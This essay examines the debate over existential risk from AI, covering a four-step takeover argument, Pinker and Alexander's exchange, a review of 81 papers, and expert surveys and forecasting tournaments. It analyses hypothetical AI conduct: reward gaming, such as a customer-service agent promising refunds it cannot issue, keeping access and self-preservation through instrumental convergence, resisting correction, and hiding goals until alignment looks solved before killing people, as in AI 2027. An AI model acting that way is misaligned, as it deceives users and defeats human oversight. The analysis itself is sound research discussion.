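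Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI build "a chain of abstract reasoning, throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Each doubtful assumption does weaken the argument, which also matters to anyone calculating a probability from it, but the assumptions can be examined separately.

Step 1 would be in doubt if developers spent more every year for several years and their systems barely improved. Uneven progress would also count against it, for example if systems became superb at mathematics but got no better at persuading people or running a project for months.

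Step 2 rests on Hinton's point that a system can earn good ratings without pursuing the intended goal. If a company rewards a customer-service agent whenever a customer reports that a problem is solved, an agent that aims only to get such reports will earn as much reward as one that aims to solve problems. The two will behave differently only when those goals conflict. For example, the first agent might promise a refund it can't issue so that the customer reports the problem as solved. Evidence against step 2 would be capable systems that keep to the intended goal in unfamiliar situations, even when they could gain by cheating and have no sign that anyone is watching. The evidence would be stronger if each new generation did this more reliably than the last.

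Part of step 3 is closer to logic than to prediction. An agent told to keep a hospital's appointment system running will do worse at this if someone revokes its access, whether or not it has feelings about access. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that very different goals give a system reason to pursue the same means, such as money, computing power and its own survival. Whether real systems act on such reasons is an empirical question. It would count against step 3 if agents on long tasks had chances to take extra permissions or copy themselves, but regularly took only what the job required. Many goals are also modest, and an agent that has to finish one report by Friday, for example, gains little from controlling the electricity grid.

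Step 4 is the hardest to test. It would look weaker if people repeatedly corrected systems that had a reason to resist, including some that researchers had deliberately trained to resist in a sealed setting. But a system too weak to win a conflict has good reason to give in, so success with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. The decisive test needs a system strong enough to win, and people would lose control if they failed it.

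### When good behaviour counts for nothing

In the worse of *AI 2027*'s two endings, a superintelligence behaves well until, in words that Pinker quotes, "it looks like alignment was solved", and then kills nearly everyone. The story is possible, but if people take bad behaviour as evidence that AI is dangerous and good behaviour as evidence that it is hiding something, no behaviour can falsify the theory.

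The blogger segyges complains that people who expect doom have "seemingly" not changed any of their opinions as AI has changed. This is too strong, since Kokotajlo and Hinton have revised their predicted dates, but it is harder to rebut as a complaint about their views on the danger itself.

One answer is to agree in advance on what would reveal a hidden goal. One team could plant a secret goal in a model and ask a second team to find it. If the second team nearly always succeeded, then using the same method on an ordinary model and finding nothing would be evidence against step 2. If it usually failed, good behaviour would remain weak evidence. Anyone who dismissed such a finding even though the method had been shown to work would be choosing to make the theory unfalsifiable.

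### What 81 papers take for granted

Academic journals do not seem to have settled this question. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the social effects of technology, examined peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and were dismayed by what they found.

On 27 September 2024 they searched two large indexes of academic literature, Scopus and Web of Science, for English-language papers that connected AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates and read the abstracts of the other 188. This left 110 papers, which they read closely, dropping 29 that didn't meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers, using a common coding sheet.

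Bareis and colleagues looked for tacit assumptions in the papers they reviewed. Many papers treat AI and humans as rivals, and take success at games and benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A considerable share describe dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or self-aware, and often assume that machines will eventually become so. The papers very often calculate dates and probabilities, which in the reviewers' view makes guesses look objective. Almost none discuss the chips, electricity, money and politics that AI depends on.

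The finding about consciousness damages the papers concerned but does little harm to the theory, because none of the four steps requires a conscious machine. Most of the papers also fail to discuss chips and electricity, which is a more serious omission. A shortage of either could stop progress at step 1, and a system that depends on people for both is easier to correct at step 4. One of the few exceptions is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who points to slowing improvement in computer hardware and diminishing returns from research, and says that extraordinary growth in machine intelligence would need extraordinary evidence. However, he is arguing against the idea that machines will surpass us by as much as we surpass mice, and step 1 requires a much smaller lead.

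Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures "can neither be proven or disproven", because the uncertainty is too great to reduce the possible futures to a manageable number of scenarios and assess each one. A reader can only judge how plausible a future is by examining the assumptions behind it. They are right about the final event and about whole stories of how it might happen, but it doesn't follow that the separate steps can't be tested. They also call the feared futures "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Their method doesn't support this claim, because a study of how papers argue can show that the arguments are bad, but not that the danger is small.

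The sample also leaves out much of the debate. The reviewers concede that two indexes don't cover every publication and that critics seem to publish elsewhere, but many of the theory's defenders do too. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate. Their sample misses Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong and the many experiments that AI companies publish only on their own websites. Because the search ended in September 2024, it also misses the evidence from the much more capable agents that followed. The reviewers had expected the indexes' strict standards to ensure good arguments, so their disappointment may be due to the journals as much as to the theory.

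Their account of the politics also needs some care. They say Andreessen was among the people whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking, but he wrote the best-known attack on that agenda.

### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is one quantity

The same questions came up when Pinker and Alexander argued in the autumn of 2026. Pinker set out four arguments in a September letter declining to debate. Alexander replied on 6 October, and Pinker followed with a long essay on 23 November.

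Pinker's first argument attacks step 1. He wrote that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, to clever people, and then to an all-knowing machine. In his view, every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Pinker had made this case at more length four years earlier in an exchange with the computer scientist Aaronson, who published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He gave the example of a basketball strategy that is clever for a player who wants to win but stupid for one who wants to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will build only "better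 and better gadgets".

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that his case needs nothing so philosophical. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. He adds that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds, and Alexander sees it in AI as well. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

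Pinker had already accepted *g* in 2022, but only as a summary, like horsepower, which is a meaningful measure but doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison is good, but it supports Alexander's argument. A lorry with more horsepower can pull a heavier load even if its driver has no idea how the engine works, and step 1 requires only that dangerous abilities improve along with the others, not that a machine be all-knowing.

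Alexander's evidence from AI is less conclusive than it looks. Developers tend to improve their models with more data of every kind, and the abilities may rise together for that reason alone. A better test would be to train a model further on mathematics alone and see whether it also improved at persuasion and hacking.

Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to dismiss. Aaronson asked him to imagine a simulated Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker replied that speed would help only so much in searching the vast space of possible theories, and that particle accelerators and clinical trials would run no faster. Aaronson disputed the first claim, because the simulation would share Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts.

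Aaronson also proposed a test, writing that by the end of the decade people would know whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. They can, and Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This counts against the idea that such systems can only repeat patterns in text. But mathematicians don't need laboratories, so it doesn't show whether experiments would hold an AI scientist back. How quickly AI systems develop new drugs would be a better indication. Even if Pinker is right about the delay, it would mainly slow a takeover that depended on new technology, and one that depended on hacking and persuasion could still go ahead.

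### Whether intelligence brings a desire for power

In 2022 Pinker warned against imagining that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He argued that people care about power and status, as well as comfort, curiosity and the well-being of loved ones, because natural selection gave them those goals. Language models have not gone through a similar process.

This reply doesn't address step 3, which doesn't mention ambition. The hospital's agent has a reason to keep its access even if it has no ambition. The reply would be strong against someone who thought that intelligence itself produces ambition.

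Pinker also wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and that someone has to build it into a system from outside. Bostrom's case for worrying about AI starts from much the same idea, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, becoming more intelligent will make a machine neither power-hungry nor kind, and the risk depends on which goals training builds in.

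*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice, reports Alexander's view that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended. Observers can check whether this happens. They can also check whether agents with no evolved drives take only what they need for a task, as Pinker's opposing account implies.

### Whether the scenarios make sense

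In his September letter, Pinker gives an example of a scenario he considers preposterous, in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He had already objected to such stories in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that they require a machine clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what its makers wanted.

This objection works well against the idea of a machine that misunderstands its instructions. But a system could understand what its designers wanted and still pursue something else that training had rewarded, just as a tax lawyer can understand exactly what legislators meant by a rule and still use the loophole. Bostrom used the paperclip machine to illustrate how little a machine's goals need depend on its intelligence, and few people have offered it as a forecast.

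Pinker opens the November essay with *AI 2027*, which is meant more seriously. In its worse ending, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, decides that the remaining people are in the way, and kills them with biological weapons and drones. This AI hasn't misunderstood anything, so the 2018 objection doesn't apply. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for very powerful systems to arrive. The passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Pinker mentions the 2027 date, which was about six weeks away when he wrote, and notes that the authors' median dates were later.

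A coherent story can still be very unlikely. Each detail in *AI 2027*, including the drones and the chemical spray that activates the weapons, makes the whole story less probable. The general claim that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on these details, so showing that the spray wouldn't work would do almost nothing to refute it.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether AI's need for chips and electricity protects us. According to Robbins, Pinker sees this dependence as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of the supply. In *AI 2027*, the machines have their own factories before they attack. Anyone can ask how many power stations, mines and chip plants could run for a month without human workers, and the answer could give years of warning. As long as it is close to none, a machine that killed everyone would soon shut down too.

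### Whether "one in five" means anything

Pinker attributes to Alexander a range of one in five to one in three, which combines figures from two posts. The higher figure dates from 2023, and for the lower one Pinker links to *My AI Opinions*, a post from June (Alexander, 2026). Robbins gives 25 to 30%. These differences are small for a guess of this kind, but they suggest that a change of five or ten points means little.

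Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". Pinker gave a fuller argument in an earlier essay about doomsday fears, where he wrote that risk assessments fail for very improbable events in complex systems because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. That is a serious objection to anyone who claims to know that a risk is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000. The objection less clearly applies to an estimate of one in five, which isn't a very small probability.

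Pinker accepts some probabilities for events that happen only once, such as the 2028 Republican nomination. In the November essay, he notes that Alexander's figures make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning that nomination, and he links to a betting market. The market's figure deserves more trust because, as with a rain forecast, anyone can check how often events that the market priced at 20% happened. Nobody, including Alexander, has such a record for extinctions.

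Alexander's estimate is still meaningful as a report of what he believes. Someone who sincerely puts the risk at one in five should support precautions that someone who puts it at one in a million would call absurd. But if Alexander had said 8% or 45%, no evidence we have now would show that he was further from the truth. Pinker's criticism is right on this point, and it supports the no-number claim.

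### What each man predicted about language models

In the September letter, Pinker asked that bets be about verifiable predictions rather than which debater wins over an audience. Both men already have a record on such predictions.

In 2022 Marcus was collecting simple questions that language models got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander (2022) argued that newer models had already fixed most of Marcus's earlier examples and that this would continue. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether each larger model would avoid the previous one's blunders. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, so Pinker's doubt was wrong, although he had hedged it and admitted in the same essay that these systems had already refuted his intuitions.

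The following February, Pinker asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It answered that this was not specified (Harvard Gazette, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, 2023). Current models answer such questions easily. Pinker said in the same interview, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve." Alexander quotes only the first half, and accuses Pinker of having found it implausible at every stage that AI would get any smarter. The second half shows that this accusation is unfair. But Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement has aged badly. The research group METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months, which is exponential growth.

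Pinker also predicted that the models' blunders would become rarer without disappearing. That has been true so far, but the prediction is so loose that hardly anything could count against it, which is the same fault Andreessen finds in the fear of AI.

Marcus defends a narrower claim in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog. He says his main point in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not fix false statements and bad reasoning. Developers have since added other methods, such as rewarding models for working through problems step by step. How the systems improved matters to engineers, but the fact that they improved matters much more to a legislator worried about step 1.

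Alexander's own best-documented prediction concerned image generators, which in June 2022 could not reliably draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it. He guessed that a few months of research would solve most such problems, and bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 a model would get every element right in at least three of five complicated prompts. He declared victory in September 2022 in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but an independent evaluation found the pictures inadequate. Two newer generators failed in January 2024. ChatGPT passed in June 2025, just before the deadline, as Alexander (2025) reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus concedes the bet but denies that AI has mastered the general skill of building a whole from its parts.

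Vitor also recalled that in 2020 Alexander had expected models with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) by about 2022. The leading language models in 2022 were more than a hundred times smaller. Alexander has predicted the direction of progress better than Pinker, but he has tended to expect it too soon.

All these predictions concern step 1. They don't test whether a model would resist correction, so Alexander's better record gives him no special authority on steps 2 to 4, where most of his disagreement with Pinker now lies.

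### Where they agree, and what evidence could settle

Robbins complains that Pinker and Alexander disagree less than they think. Both say that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. They agree less about bans than this suggests, since Robbins also reports that Alexander thinks the alternative to successful alignment research is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Still, Pinker favours legislation even though he thinks the probabilities are worthless.

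Evidence could settle much of the rest. Researchers can find out whether training in one skill improves others, whether agents take more power than their tasks require, and how long machines could keep themselves running without people, but the answers may not come in time. Bareis and colleagues fault the literature for failing to say which warning signs to look for, and they cite Yudkowsky's view that clear evidence of AGI may appear only in the last two years before it arrives. Pinker expects more warning. He told the Gazette that people who fear a new technology imagine the worst and forget the countermeasures others will take. His argument about experiments also implies that even a brilliant machine could learn only as fast as real-world experiments allow. If Yudkowsky is right, a legislature that waits for clear evidence may not finish in time; the European Union, for example, took more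 than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force.

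## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found

Legislators who cannot wait for clear evidence can still ask informed people what they expect, as researchers have done many times. For similar-sounding outcomes, one group's typical answer is below 1% and another's is about 50%. Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

Estimates in the news are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade. These figures can't sensibly be averaged because, unlike responses to a survey, they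 answer different questions.

### Thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. Grace's team questioned 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, conducted in 2024 and published in 2026. The team invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and, since the 2023 survey, people who have published in a leading journal.

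The central question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so it covers existential risk and not just extinction. Each respondent gets one of three versions at random: one has no time limit, one covers the next 100 years, and one covers only catastrophes that happen because people cannot control AI.

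In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the two general versions of the question and 10% for the version about loss of control. That is incoherent, because a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than a catastrophe in general. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently changed the answer.

The researchers also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that, of the 1,321 people who answered the version without a time limit, the middle 90% gave answers from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

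Alexander reports that over half of the researchers in the 2024 wave gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the share giving at least 10% a year earlier was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. Worry may have grown, but the 2023 share varied by 13 percentage points with wording alone, so the rise could be smaller than it looks.

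### The people who did not reply

In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% replied. With a response rate that low, the bias could be large. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered 0%, the median risk estimate for the whole group would be 0%. The size of any bias depends on how much the views of those who replied differ from the views of those who didn't.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the team tried to keep the two groups alike. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Extinction came up no earlier than the third page, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest. A similar survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a response rate of only 4%.

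Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%. This is the most useful check, because people who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire to raise the alarm about it. Only about one respondent in ten called the subject a particular interest.

So the 5% figure probably does not result from alarmed people choosing to respond. But the same check weakens the figure as expert testimony, because if people who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure may depend little on what AI researchers know.

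Some bias remains, and not all of it exaggerates the risk. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was higher. Of the tens of thousands of people who did not answer the 2024 survey, twelve explained why. Two of them said they declined partly to avoid helping the campaign against AI or drawing attention away from present harms, but twelve people are far too few to show how common that motive is.

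Self-selection has a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event about the danger. Before a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the question without a time limit. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper attributes the gap with the researchers' 5% largely to who came, but also mentions changes to the question, the use of bands instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress.

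In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a small summit for leaders in existential safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and the estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. People seldom build a career around a danger they consider negligible, so a high median from this group is unsurprising. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%, and another declined to count a future without today's humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it.

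### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, Grace's team also asked when very capable machines would arrive. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

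Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. The researchers who ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the risk of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given as percentages. Perhaps people who write "5%" mean only that the risk is small.

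AI Impacts reasonably replies that someone who means one in a million and wants a round number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are too high to be attempts at writing a tiny number. The effect of examples and format has also been found only once. But if a few examples and a change of format can move people's answers that far, those people had no settled probability in mind. There is also no reason to think that the lower answer is the true one.

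Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in one of the surveys and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction or what it could do by then. Grace answers that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. Both are right, because the question can show whether researchers dismiss the danger but is too vague to measure it. The survey team concedes that it doesn't know which bad outcomes people have in mind, and that some written comments mention things other than extinction.

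### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the estimates. Of 1,090 people emailed for the survey, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 111 replied and rated their agreement with nine statements. One cluster of respondents thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and also tended to think that we could always turn off an AI that misbehaved and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. A second cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

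This fits the finding by Koçak and colleagues that optimists and pessimists differ mainly about what will cause what. But Severin Field's respondents did not divide neatly into two groups. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. That position is reasonable and useful for legislators to know about, since a person can think the danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

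The least worried respondents also knew least about the theory of AI risk. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the paper's table.) Severin Field suggests that better explanation of such ideas would help, but the causation may run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also exaggerates the pattern, because about one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and most of those came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the survey. The most worried respondents, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

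### When 100 billion dollars counts as a catastrophe

The most alarming figures come from a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments take no new measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

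"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would qualify because it did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, although it killed fewer than 2,000 people. As the paper describes the scale, the level below "catastrophic" ends at $10 billion, which leaves no obvious place for a loss of $50 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn that different experts may have pictured different harms, and that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below the 10% line.

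The paper explicitly cautions against inferring a high overall probability of catastrophe from these figures, because the experts never estimated the overall probability and the risks are likely to be correlated. The same cyberattack, for example, could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and the product of a race between companies. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but this calculation assumes the risks are independent.

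With "pragmatic" safeguards, the estimates fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for misaligned AI. Nobody told the experts what the safeguards were, so each had to imagine a set of policies. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, since they state in a footnote that their figures summarise beliefs "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

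### The tournament of 2022

Surveys don't reward respondents for thinking hard. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. From June to October, 169 people worked on questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, first alone and then in teams. Roughly half were *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and the rest were mostly specialists in one of the threats.

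The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The expert medians come from only about 30 people.

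The choice of threshold changes which danger ranks as more likely. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. A hostile AI might search for survivors in places that bombs would miss, such as some remote islands.

People soon repeat figures like these without saying which group gave them. For example, Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters gave extinction caused by AI this century "roughly a 3% chance". That figure is from the experts alone and is about eight times the superforecasters' estimate.

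#### Paying people to predict their own extinction

Tournaments usually pay for accuracy. A common scoring rule charges a forecaster the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects to pay

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Honesty is therefore the cheapest policy. With extinction the first term disappears, because if the event happens nobody will be there to collect. That leaves (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* is zero. Forecasters who cared only about their score would report no risk at all, whatever they believed.

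For questions about years after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, with the closest predictions scoring best. The organisers can calculate these scores immediately. The hope is that careful people will converge on the best answer, so that the easiest way to predict the others' forecasts is to work out that answer oneself. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

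The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, which weakens these results as an argument for calm. Superforecasters also outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. It is therefore hard to tell whether their higher scores reflect knowledge of the world or knowledge of what their colleagues think.

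#### Months of argument, and no agreement

The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other, but the two groups did not. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. McCluskey also thought that participants were trying to persuade each other on too many questions. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, which left little time for the points on which the AI estimates depended. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype of the kind that had preceded earlier disappointments.

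A follow-up survey suggests that superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mainly about what happens after very capable AI arrives (steps 2 to 4 of the argument for takeover), rather than whether it will arrive (step 1). When asked to assume that AGI exists by 2070, the superforecasters who took part raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The assumption narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold.

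Alexander found the result awkward and lowered his own p(doom) from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He joked that this was as far as the "mysterious-number-generating lobe" of his brain would go, candidly acknowledging that the figure came from intuition.

### What the forecasters got right by 2025

By 2025 the organisers could check the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. On three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given probabilities of between 7% and 20% to the scores that the models achieved,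 and experts between 21% and 44%. Across all four questions, the average probability was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

The experts' success in forecasting AI is not a strong reason to believe their 3%, because they were less accurate than superforecasters on clean energy. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The real price was $7.50. Experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to be removed from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. Specialists may expect more from technology in general, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen.

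The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

The institute then tested whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions tended to share a view of long-run risk, which would have been some reason to trust them on extinction. The correlations were all close to zero. The test was small, with 38 questions and only a few about AI, so it does not prove that short-run skill is worthless for long-run questions. But for now the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse. More questions will resolve in 2030, including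 whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

The forecasters' underestimate of AI progress does not directly imply that the risk is higher than they thought. Someone who expected AI to be harmless at any level of ability could learn that it is arriving sooner without changing their risk estimate. The institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4 had appeared, and most did not want to change their answers, according to Astral Codex Ten.

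### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters no longer seem as sceptical as they did in 2022. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, they expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did. Among those who assume that it arrives this century, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's likely effect on society about twice as much as experts had.

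The AGI question is about when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, not when it will exist. This wording makes the answer checkable, but it is easy to misread. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records a dispute about a similar question. The institute had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had expected 23% of panelists to *say* that AI best matched the rapid scenario. A forecaster might be certain both that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

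In Wave 9 of the panel, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chance of a measurable outcome, the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period because of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the estimates for two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

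The forecast risk is therefore about five times as high with rapid progress in the long run, and about twelve times as high by 2030. Worried and unworried forecasters agreed that the main reason is that faster progress gives society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

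The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the probability of this by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Many airliner crashes kill more than 50 people. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires a machine with a goal of its own. It would be correct to report that "experts expect an AI disaster", but readers would probably imagine a different kind of event.

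These figures are also hard to reconcile with the Delphi study's. The panel put the chance of any such event by 2031, from any AI cause, at no more than 25%. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold was a million deaths rather than 50, or losses above $100 billion. The difference may be partly due to the Delphi study's broader definition, which includes damage to democracy and privacy, and partly to its use of means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the panel's figures are medians.

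| Outcome | Who answered | By when | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI** | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | median 0.38% | Hadshar |
| | 29 AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | median 3% | Hadshar |
| **Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment** | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | no date | median 5% | AI Impacts |
| | 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | not stated | over half gave 10% or more | Alexander |
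| | 59 existential-safety leaders, 2026 | 2100 | median 25% | survey before their summit |
| | audience at a Harvard event | no date | median in the 40–60% band | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| **Over 10% of humanity dead within five years because of AI** | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | median 2.13% | Hadshar |
| | 30 AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | median 12% | Hadshar |
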